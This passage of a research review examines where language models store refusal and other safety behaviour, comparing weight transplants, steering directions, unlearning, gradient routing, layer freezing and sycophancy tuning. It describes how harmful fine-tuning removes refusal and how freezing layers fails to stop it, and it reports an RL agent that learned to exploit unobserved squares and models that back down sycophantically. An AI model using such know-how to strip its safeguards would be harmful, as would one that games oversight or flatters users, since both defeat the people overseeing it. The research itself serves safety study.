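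A more basic problem is that a "refusal direction" may partly represent harm, just as a probe for refusal may only be detecting harmful requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports in its review of earlier work that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by token position and found that the two directions have different causal effects. Some attacks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

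A claim that refusal is "in the middle layers" can refer to recognizing harm, deciding to refuse, or producing the words of a refusal. These steps can occur at different layers and different tokens.

### Transplanting weights

Training changes weights, so a fairly direct way to test where refusal is stored is to copy the changed weights into another model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into an unaligned model with the same architecture, then counted how often the modified model refused.

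Their largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B and the model it was trained from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have 28 layers. They chose 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the other model answered. To measure over-refusal, they also chose 100 harmless prompts on which the models disagreed in the same way.

| Weights from the safety-trained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
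|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| Five whole layers at the start, middle or end | 8 each | 0 each |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLPs of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| MLPs of layers 20–23 | 11 | 0 |

The MLPs transferred far more refusals than attention did, but they contain about seven times as many weights in this architecture, so the number of refusals per weight was roughly equal. Attention may also matter more than the table suggests because an unaligned model may already have heads that carry information about harm to the last token, in which case replacing them would change little. Similarly, most of Llama's strongest opinion heads existed before instruction tuning.

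Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into seven groups of four layers. Layers 8–11 transferred more refusals than any other group, which supports the idea that refusal is somewhat concentrated there. These four layers are 14% of the total, and their MLPs transferred 21% as many refusals as all the MLPs together.

Refusal is also widely distributed in these results. No group of layers came close to the 61 refusals that all the MLP weights transferred together, and the second half of the model transferred more than the first half, which contains layers 8–11. The groups also depend on one another. Layers 16–19 transferred at most 7 refusals alone, but adding them to layers 8–11 raised the total from 13 to 29. RealSafe had refused all 100 prompts during selection, so roughly 39 refusals seem to need something besides the MLP weights, although attention alone transferred only 8.

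A stepwise search repeatedly added whichever remaining group produced the most refusals. The totals were 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and 61, so six groups produced slightly more refusals than all seven. Zong and colleagues take the final drop as evidence that aligned groups can interfere with one another, but it could easily be noise. Every step but the last picks the best of several noisy results, which tends to inflate the total, whereas the last step has only one group left to add.

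They also ran six searches on smaller sets of 30 harmful prompts, three for this pair and three for a 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B pair. Layers 8–11 came first in all six, but by very little:

| Prompt set | RealSafe pair: layers 8–11, best other group | Llama pair: layers 8–11, best other group |
|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 7, 6 | 2, 1 |
| SGXSTest | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| AdvBench | 10, 9 | 1, 0 |

Layers 8–11 ranked first in four searches by a single refusal. The other two searches were ties, broken by counting other safe answers. If each search had picked a group of layers at random, all six would have agreed about once in 25,000 tries, so their agreement is some evidence that the result was not chance. But the searches share two model pairs, so they are not six independent tests.

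Random sampling of the models' answers adds uncertainty. The three search orders for the RealSafe pair end with the same model, because by then all seven groups are in place, yet that model refused 3, 3 and 6 of the prompts in a separate set of 30 harmless ones. Differences of a few refusals, including those between single layers, are therefore weak evidence. On SGXSTest, the MLP of layer 8 alone transferred 5 refusals, while layers 8 and 10 together transferred none.

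Transferring the wanted refusals also transferred some over-refusal. All the MLP weights transferred 33 mistaken refusals, compared with 1 for layers 8–11. The researchers selected prompts on which the two models disagreed, so the 33 isn't a typical over-refusal rate. It does show that the weights for refusing harmful requests overlap with those for refusing harmless ones. Adding more groups generally increased both kinds of refusal. However, the larger test lists different search orders for harmful and harmless prompts, so its peak of 64 proper refusals and the 23 mistaken ones reported for six groups may come from different combinations.

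These transplants test whether aligned weights are enough to make an unaligned model refuse. They don't show that RealSafe itself needs layers 8–11. A transplanted group also receives input from layers it wasn't trained with, so a small effect doesn't prove that its weights matter little in the original model.

### Harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for harm and refusal at separate depths. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages that refuses harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first replace the usual MLP with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through 6 of 128 small networks.

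One study computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal direction from refusals and compliant replies. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages tested had an average cosine of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the model seems to represent harm similarly across these languages. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with an average cosine no larger than 0.10 at any layer.

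Refused and answered requests differed most clearly along the harm direction at layer 9. The overall difference between refusing and complying grew mostly in later layers, with its length rising from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal near the end. The growing length is weak evidence for this, because residual-stream vectors often get longer with depth, and layer 18 has unusually large ones. The small cosine between the harm and refusal directions is better evidence that they are different signals. But the two directions come from different tokens as well as different layers, so the cosine doesn't show that depth accounts for the difference.

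The next experiment added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the model. Compared with a pass without this addition, the logit lens showed that the log-probability of a refusal token was 1.70 higher at layer 10, 1.62 higher at layer 12 and 0.62 higher at layer 14. At the output, it was 1.31 lower.

Repeating the push at every token the model wrote did change its replies. In the main result, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length. It also refused 4% of harmless requests. The effect depended strongly on the layer:

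| Layer of the repeated push | Harmful requests newly refused |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

Layer 10 has a rate of 80% here but 65% in the main result, so small differences between layers are unreliable. The decline after layer 10 is larger, plausibly because many of the layers that respond to the harm signal have already run by layer 12 or 14, so a push there comes too late. The success at layer 5 doesn't mean the model normally detects harm that early.

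Kompella and Mahajan infer that the refusal develops over many tokens and can't be detected in a single pass. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two tests differed in both how often they applied the push and what they measured. The single-pass test measured one token's probability, while the repeated test judged whole replies. Even without a push, the refusal token had a log-probability of about −38 at the output, or roughly two chances in 10¹⁷, so the model was very unlikely to start a refusal at that point, perhaps because it writes its reasoning first. A fairer test would apply the push once, let the model finish its reply and then check for a refusal.

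A gradient-based estimate of how much each component raises or lowers the refusal token's logit gave +9.5 for the experts in layer 18 and −8.9 for attention in the same layer, with all other layers near zero. Halving that attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, while perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 9%. Reducing the output to a quarter of its original size made the model refuse only 37% of those requests and nearly doubled perplexity, so attention in layer 18 doesn't simply suppress refusal. Editing the individual heads with the highest scores had no clear effect.

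Layer 18 is also the last layer, where the model prepares every token it outputs. Running the same analysis on ordinary words would show whether the large contributions there are specific to refusal.

The second-model check used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. The gradient-based estimate again found a late writer, at layer 47, and an attention component working against it, at layer 40. Strengthening late experts raised refusals to at most 59% before the text broke down. These results support the general arrangement of a late writer and an opposing component. The check doesn't test whether refusal builds up over generation, because the Qwen model doesn't write out its reasoning first.

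### Early and late layers in Llama

Kasliwal and colleagues wanted to strengthen refusal by changing only a small part of a model's weights. To choose that part, they ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on a harmful prompt, once followed by the opening words of a refusal and once by those of a compliant reply. They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP output channel, one of the 4,096 numbers an MLP adds to the residual stream, affects the difference in next-token prediction between the two runs.

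In an analysis that left out layer 0, the top 20% of channels lay mostly in layers 1 to 6 and layer 31, with few in between. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that the early layers form a representation of the request and the last layer finalizes the output.

A simpler explanation is the choice of runs. Both runs contain the same harmful prompt, so a layer that recognizes harm in the prompt does the same thing in each, and comparing the runs doesn't reveal its role. The runs differ only in the opening words of the reply. Early layers process those words and the last layer prepares the next one, so a similar pattern might appear for any two contrasting openings, such as a cheerful one and a gloomy one.

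The selected channels overlapped across five categories of harm. On average, each pair of categories shared 57% of the channels selected for either one, compared with about 11% for random sets of this size. The overlap could come from a shared refusal mechanism or from channels that respond to the opening words of almost any reply.

A better test of the location is whether editing the selected channels increases refusal more than editing others. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated their training with the same settings on the lowest-ranked channels. The table shows the average percentage-point increase in refusal of harmful prompts across the five categories.

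| Model | Highest-ranked channels | Lowest-ranked channels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46 | 43 |

The ranking mattered in Llama, but editing the lowest-ranked channels still produced about half the increase. In Gemma, editing them produced nearly the full increase, though with more over-refusal in one category. Truthfulness edits at random attention heads gave a similar result.

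Choosing channels sometimes made the edit more selective. For requests about crime, editing Llama's MLP outputs without choosing channels gave 86.0% refusal of harmful prompts and 15.4% over-refusal. Editing only the chosen channels lowered these rates to 83.6% and 2.6%. For sexual content, however, choosing channels increased over-refusal from 3.8% to 7.2%, with almost no change in refusal of harmful prompts. Each result comes from a single training run.

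### Layers 9, 20 and 31 in Gemma

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its system prompt contains. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each kind of refusal, removed those features at one of the model's 42 layers, and had another model rate compliance from 0 to 5.

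| Layer | Harm features removed, harmful requests | Harm features removed, questions about the model | Self-reference features removed, questions about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | not given | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.20 |

The effect on harmful requests was about as large at layer 31 as at layer 20. At layer 20, the harm features mattered mainly for harmful requests, but at layer 31 they also affected refusals to answer questions about the model. Many of these features concerned instructions and procedures at layer 9, while those at layer 31 included apologies and warnings.

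Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the two kinds of refusal have separate circuits. But the result at layer 31 would fit at least as well if separate detectors fed a shared late stage that produces the language of refusal. The experiment tested only three layers, with at most 20 test prompts per category, so it can't settle which explanation is right. The near-zero effect at layer 9 also isn't strong evidence that harm processing starts later, because later layers may have repaired the loss.

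A second experiment shows that a direction can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. Adding the harm direction at layer 20 while the model responded to questions about itself raised the rate of words and phrases associated with harmful content from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same length, the rate was at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it said that answering could be harmful instead of describing itself as a language model. A phrase-based test that counted both kinds of wording as refusals would miss this change.

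### Comparing the layers

The table lists what each method tested. "Stored" means weights from those layers made another model refuse, which is only partial evidence about where the original model stores the behavior.

| Study | Model | Method | Claim type | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models | Direction removed everywhere | Necessary | No particular layer |
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models | Direction added at one layer | Sufficient | 26–78% of depth |
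| Miao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probe | Readable | Best at 22 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Probe | Readable | Best at 25 |
| Zong and colleagues | RealSafe pair | Weight transplant | Stored | Many; slight peak at 8–11 |
| Zong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B pair | Weight transplant | Stored | Mainly the first half |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | Harm direction | Readable (harm) | Around 9–11 |
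| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | Push at every token | Sufficient | Best at 5–10 |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | Attribution to the refusal token | Written | 18 |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Attribution to the refusal token | Written | 47 |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Attribution after a reply has begun | Written | 1–6 and 31 |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Features removed | Necessary | 20 and 31, of three tested |

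*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that apply one block of weights several times in a row. These models have no fixed layer to which refusal could be assigned.

The middle-layer and late-layer results for Sarvam-30B are compatible, because a model can recognize harm at layer 9 and still write the first word of a refusal at layer 18. The two results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are also compatible, because Miao and colleagues read the state at the end of the prompt, whereas Kasliwal and colleagues compared replies that had already begun. Layer 22 is also only an approximate location. When Miao and colleagues used it to correct refusals of harmless but emotional requests, over-refusal fell from 21.35% to 7.29%. The same correction at a neighboring layer gave 7.81%, a difference of about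 one answer across 128 harmless requests.

Attention heads can write along the refusal direction even when transplants depend mostly on MLPs, because the heads can carry a signal between tokens while MLP weights hold much of what training changed.

The emphasis on layers 8–11 is harder to reconcile with the early-and-late pattern, since both concern MLPs in models of the Llama-3.1-8B family. Part of the difference probably arises because the unaligned model can already write "I cannot". It may therefore not need new weights in the last layer, even though that layer matters whenever the model produces those words. Both studies also show only that changes in certain places are sufficient, so one set of layers can be enough in a transplant and another in an edit without either being the only place that stores refusal.

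Zong and colleagues' results still conflict between the two model pairs they tested. With the RealSafe pair, the second half of the layers transferred 44 refusals on the larger prompt set and the first half transferred 24. With the Llama pair, the first half transferred 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three sets of 30 prompts, and the second half transferred 0, 2 and 0. The method and the type of claim are the same, so the difference must come from the models, their training or the prompts. The Llama comparison may also include more than safety training, because the paper describes the safety-trained Llama as a fine-tuned version of the instruct model but names the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as its partner. If the partner was the base model, the transplanted weights would also carry general instruction tuning.

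## Tests with planted knowledge, and unlearning that depends on location

When two methods place refusal in different layers, researchers have no known correct location to check them against. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking one locating method against another is circular. Such a check measures only whether the two methods agree, and both may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a location first and training the model so that a piece of knowledge ends up there.

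### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which were all the weights except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers. They then continued training two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion. When a training text contained a profile, they updated only its group's weights by setting the gradient to zero everywhere else. Ordinary text, mixed in to preserve general abilities, updated the whole model. When they gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized the data well enough.

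They used these models to test unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it no longer has particular knowledge. The methods had to remove three groups of profiles and keep three others. The researchers scored each weight by how much it had changed, then calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random weight from the forgotten groups has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. Suppose two weights from the forgotten groups changed by 5 and 2, and three other weights changed by 3, 1 and 1. The weight from the forgotten groups changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

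For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method was SimNPO, which scored 0.515. It trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad examples and doesn't look for a location. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose what to edit, both scored 0.500. The researchers told another method which weights to change, and it scored 0.915. It couldn't alter any other weights, so it probably fell short of 1 because some of the planted weights hardly moved. If the score measured only the size of the change, 0.915 would mean that about 17% of the planted weights didn't move at all.

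We can learn little about layers from these numbers, because the planted weights are scattered at random and every eligible layer has about the same share of them. Even a method that picked the most important layers for recalling a fact and changed everything in them would score about 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues checked AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the components that each can edit, and found no better precision. In early trials, planting the data in whole attention heads and MLP neurons worked about as well as scattering it, so it may be possible to confine each group to a few layers. The planted content is also factual, and a model may store a disposition such as refusal quite differently.

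### A circuit with a known answer

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit-tracing methods more directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained a model to do the Mary-and-John task through a known circuit, then used each method to rank the connections between the model's components. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it.

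The best method, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, scored 0.81, and several related methods scored between 0.71 and 0.78. Random rankings averaged 0.44 over three tries instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Surprisingly, exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.28, so it tended to rank the true connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, or that testing connections one at a time poorly predicts what happens when several change together. Too few examples would normally push the score toward 0.5, not far below it, so the second explanation seems more likely, unless this one model is unusual.

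The benchmark's other models have no complete answer key, so the score measures how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the whole model's behavior. Exact patching narrowly scored best on this measure for GPT-2 on the same task. But as the XOR networks showed, a good score doesn't prove that a method found the circuit the model normally uses.

### Does it help to edit the right weights?

An accurate location could still be useful if it improved unlearning. The table shows results for email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model from Boglioni and colleagues. The middle columns give the share of answer tokens that the model still got right, and the last column gives the change, in points, in its MMLU knowledge score.

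| Method | AUC | Data to forget | Data to keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| Told the location | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

The informed method did far less damage to general knowledge than SimNPO. MemFlex matched the informed method in all three output columns, even though it placed its changes no better than chance. However, MemFlex left the model much less confident in the answers it was supposed to keep.

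The methods also differed in whether forgotten data came back after further training on other people's data. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex again output many of the forgotten email addresses. SimNPO resisted this better, and the informed method resisted it best. For phone and driver's license numbers, however, SimNPO and the informed method were equally resistant, and the larger model treated with MemFlex output no phone numbers.

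The comparison lacks an important control. The informed method used a different training objective from SimNPO, and none of the four methods applied that objective to the wrong weights. The informed method's advantage could therefore come partly from the objective, or from changing only a small part of the model.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, had already run a control of this kind. An MLP's output is a sum, m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + …, where m_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is the vector that neuron writes. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on facts about fictitious authors. When training on the facts they would later try to remove, they updated only a random 10% of these vectors. They then tried to remove those facts by editing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

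Editing the right vectors worked no better than editing the wrong ones. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two ways of scoring the balance between forgetting and retention, every p-value was above 0.3. For example, one method scored 0.619 in Llama with the right vectors and 0.625 with the wrong ones. Five runs per comparison can't rule out a small advantage, but a large one would probably have shown up. Lee and colleagues also tried to make each MLP's output match that of a model that had never learned the facts. Editing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as editing the right ones.

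For example, suppose learning a fact added a vector d to v_1, and a prompt about the fact gives activations m_1 = 2 and m_2 = 1. The added vector then contributes 2d to the MLP's output. Subtracting 2d from v_2 cancels this, so the output on this prompt is the same as if the model had never learned the fact. But the fact is still in v_1, and it will reappear on any prompt that activates the first neuron without the second, or if later training changes v_2.

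Lee and colleagues judged forgetting by the model's outputs on the relevant facts, and a cancellation like this can pass that test. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that forgotten email addresses returned least often after the informed edit.

### When a better location makes removal last

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of hidden failure in facts that models had learned in ordinary training. They compared two ways of choosing which components to edit. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, selects the components with the largest effect on the answer. The other method selects the MLPs that retrieve a fact about a subject and add it to the residual stream, where later components use it to produce the answer.

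To find these lookup MLPs for athletes and their sports, they trained probes at every layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply. Probes need a small set of possible answers, so for more varied facts they used patching to identify first the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

The researchers fine-tuned the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using the same number of weights whether the components were chosen by output tracing, by lookup or at random. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better when the questions were changed to multiple choice. After retraining on half of the original facts, models with these edits recovered the other half more slowly or not at all. Probes also found more of the new answer inside them. Output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, in line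 with what Hase and colleagues found for causal tracing. It tended to select components that extract a fact, so the fact could remain in the residual stream for other components to use.

This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that right and wrong vectors were both scattered through the whole model. A wrong vector could cancel a fact in the same layer that added it, whereas Guo and colleagues compared different stages of the computation. An edit at the extraction stage may block only one way of expressing a fact, while an edit at the lookup stage changes what all the later layers receive. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old fact came back, and the difference between the two edits should be largest in that test.

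The lookup MLPs are in particular layers, so the study supports a claim about layers for factual recall, which a finding of scattered weights could not. But nobody planted these facts, so there is no independent check that the chosen MLPs store them. The experiments show that edits there last longer than edits at the other sites tested.

### Storage and the best place to edit

Even when a method correctly locates a stored fact, that location may not be the best place to intervene. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added alongside them. A locating method distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. The researchers compared unlearning through each route for 36 facts, with about 6 million editable weights each time. Editing the adapter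 worked better for 35 of the 36, and the storage location matched the better place to edit for only 17.

The 17 is less informative than it looks. If half of the facts were planted in the adapter and half in the model's own weights, as the 18 matched pairs in the locating test suggest, the match rate had to be close to half, because editing the adapter worked better nearly every time. The experiment mainly shows that the adapter was easier to edit. It is still a counterexample to the rule of editing where a fact is stored, because editing the adapter worked better even for facts in the model's own weights.

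Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing which MLP weights to edit in the larger model from Boglioni and colleagues. The ranking depended on the unlearning objective. A method based on causal effects fell from first with NPO, the objective that SimNPO simplifies, to eighth with SimNPO, while another method rose from eighth to second. With a third objective, the ranking also depended on whether the data included birth cities.

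Lee and colleagues found that editing random vectors beat three published locating methods on TOFU, the dataset of fictitious authors. On data derived from TOFU, Qian and colleagues found that a random choice beat seven of the nine alternatives. On the planted personal data, however, random choice came ninth of ten with one objective and last with the other. The models also differed, so the dataset may not fully explain the difference, but a finding that location doesn't help on TOFU clearly shouldn't be generalized to all unlearning.

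### Creating a location during training

Developers can choose where a model will learn something before training it, instead of searching for that knowledge afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add spare neurons, steer the updates from unwanted data toward them during training, and delete them at the end. The method restricts only the learning signal, so the model still uses all its weights to make predictions during training.

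This may look like a complicated substitute for leaving the unwanted data out. The advantage is that routing can work when developers have labeled only part of that data. Cloud and colleagues call the proposed mechanism absorption:

1. Labeled examples train the spare neurons to represent the unwanted material.
2. Those neurons then also help predict unlabeled examples of the same kind.
3. The prediction error on those examples is smaller, so the rest of the model has less reason to learn the material.

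One test routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a 20-layer model. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

They trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse on the other stories, and the harm grew with the share of data they routed. With complete labels, filtering made the knowledge hardest to restore by retraining.

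A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the prediction loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After brief training to repair the model and a small amount of retraining on virology, the increases were 0.03 on ordinary text and 0.18 on virology text. Most of the initial damage was therefore general and easy to repair, but a smaller loss specific to virology remained.

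Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. If w is a weight and g its gradient on a training text, the update is

new w = w − η M g

where η is the learning rate. For text labeled as unwanted, M is 1 in the reserved part of the model and 0 elsewhere. For text labeled as safe, the researchers switch the reserved part off, so the rest learns to work without it. Unlabeled text updates everything. The earlier method blocked gradients as they passed backward through chosen layers, which disrupted training more and still let unwanted text change some of the weights it was supposed to leave alone.

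In a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, the reserved part was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in every layer. Removing it erased more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text had no label, but also made the model's English somewhat worse. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though these are all tiny by current standards.

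Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same performance on other subjects, it retained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, but training took about 6% more compute. It needed 92 million tokens of retraining to relearn the biology, the same as after strict filtering. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a trained model's representations of unwanted material, needed 13 million.

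This durability is strong evidence that most of the removed knowledge was in the reserved part. But the reserved part runs through every layer, so even this result doesn't tie the knowledge to a particular layer. It also doesn't show where ordinary training would have put the same knowledge.

### From knowledge to behavior

Cloud and colleagues also tested routing on a behavior, using a small agent on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent can reach diamond squares or ghost squares, and its trainers want it to go only to diamonds. The trainers can see which kind it reached in only some episodes, and the agent can tell which squares are observed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid observed ghost squares and seek out nearby unobserved ones.

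To apply routing, the researchers gave the agent two expert modules and sent updates from observed diamond episodes to one and updates from observed ghost episodes to the other. Unobserved episodes trained the whole network. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares observed, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. Like deleting spare neurons, though, this approach requires the remaining parts of the network to work by themselves, which Cloud and colleagues note won't always be the case.

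The agent had about 273,000 parameters and a choice of two goals, so it was far simpler than a language model that flatters or deceives its users. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same expand, route and delete procedure to unintended behaviors in models of 8 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning. Its supervised fine-tuning experiments use models of up to 32 billion parameters, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work on gradient routing.

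## What a wrong location does to safety training, monitoring and steering

Most safety work, unlike gradient routing, starts from a finished model and a published layer number. If the number is wrong, the damage depends on whether engineers use it for training, monitoring or steering.

### Freezing the "safety layers"

Further training often weakens a model's refusals, even when the new data is harmless. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposed protecting a short run of middle layers that, by its measurements, distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones. The researchers found where this range begins and ends by scaling the weights of candidate layers and measuring how over-refusal changed. Their method, SPPFT, freezes those layers during later fine-tuning by setting their gradients to zero. They reported that it preserved much of the model's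 safety and took less computation than full fine-tuning.

If freezing a block of layers preserves a model's safety training, that is weak evidence that safety is located there, because freezing any large block limits how much further training can change the model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the published range for safety is layers 6–14. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) froze only the bottom six layers of the same model, which share at most one layer with that range, and then trained it on ten examples that normally undo its safety training. The jailbreak rate was 1.15%, compared with 99.80% without freezing. *Surgery* (2026) describes studies that point to other layers, including layers 0–12, roughly the first 20 layers, and, in Qwen2-7B, the last layer. An NC State News post describes work that freezes individual neurons instead, on the view that neurons are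 the basic unit of safety.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the control that the original claim needed in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned four models on a hundred harmful examples while freezing either the published range of layers or the same number of layers elsewhere. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, as a range over three training runs.

| Model | Published range | Before training | No freeze | Published range frozen | Other layers frozen |
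|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

In none of the four could they tell the published range apart from the control.

They also looked for a location of their own in six models. At every token, they replaced the damaged model's state after one layer with the original model's state on the same text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored refusal when done at about layer 15 or later. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the harmful training. Refusal still fell from 92–96% to 0–1%, but the layer where the swap restored it moved up to 27 or 28. The first location correctly showed where the original model's state was enough to restore refusal, but it didn't show whether training could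 remove refusal by changing other layers.

Freezing did help when there was little harmful data. Llama kept refusing after five or ten harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5% of a mixed training set was harmful, it still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8–14%. The small amount of harmful data may explain the good result with ten examples at the bottom of Llama-2. SPPFT's original tests also used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, not deliberate training on harmful answers.

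Even with a hundred examples, freezing the layers that Lee and colleagues had chosen made replies less harmful in all six models, according to Llama Guard, while freezing other layers had almost no such benefit. The share of replies that neither refused nor gave harmful content rose from 7% to 30%. So the chosen layers did matter somewhat, and a provider worried about a few bad examples in a customer's data could reasonably freeze them. But freezing them would not be a reliable defense against a customer who controls the data.

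### Training 64 heads against sycophancy

Pinpoint tuning trains only the components thought to produce a behavior and freezes the rest. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied models that back down when a user asks "are you sure?". They replaced each attention head's output with its output on a version of the prompt where the user agreed, and ranked the heads by how much this reduced the probability of an apology. When they replaced the top heads' outputs with averages, one head after another, Llama-2-13B's apology rate fell from 100% to 18%.

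They then trained only the top 64 heads, about 4% of the total, on conversations where the model stands by correct answers and revises wrong ones. "Confidence" below is the share of cases where the model didn't apologize, and "truthfulness" is the share of correct answers it kept. GSM8K is the school math test.

| Part of Llama-2-13B trained | Confidence | Truthfulness | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
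| None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| All weights | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| 64 chosen heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads, average of five sets | 60.1 | 74.1 | not given |
| LoRA adapter, no chosen heads | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |

The random heads produced 81% of the gain in truthfulness. The chosen heads were still better, by 2.7 times the standard deviation among the random sets, so they seem to be an efficient place to train. For confidence, the advantage was only 1.6 standard deviations. The method also doesn't need a location to protect math ability, since the LoRA adapter protected it at least as well.

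When users stated an opinion instead of expressing doubt, the tuned model agreed with them almost as often as before (81.3%, down from 83.5%). The training conversations are at least as likely to explain this as the location of the tuning, because training all the weights only lowered agreement to 80.7%. The location could also be a cause, since in a later Llama model the heads that carry a stated opinion mostly differ from those that respond to doubt alone.

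Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, have since used pinpoint tuning as a baseline on true-or-false questions. Their method needs neither a location nor the correct answers. It samples a group of replies, each with a prediction of how the others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. This cut the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%. Pinpoint tuning and ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic examples performed comparably. Pinpoint tuning therefore still works on a newer test, but this isn't evidence that sycophancy has to be treated at particular heads.

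### The dispute over safety subspaces

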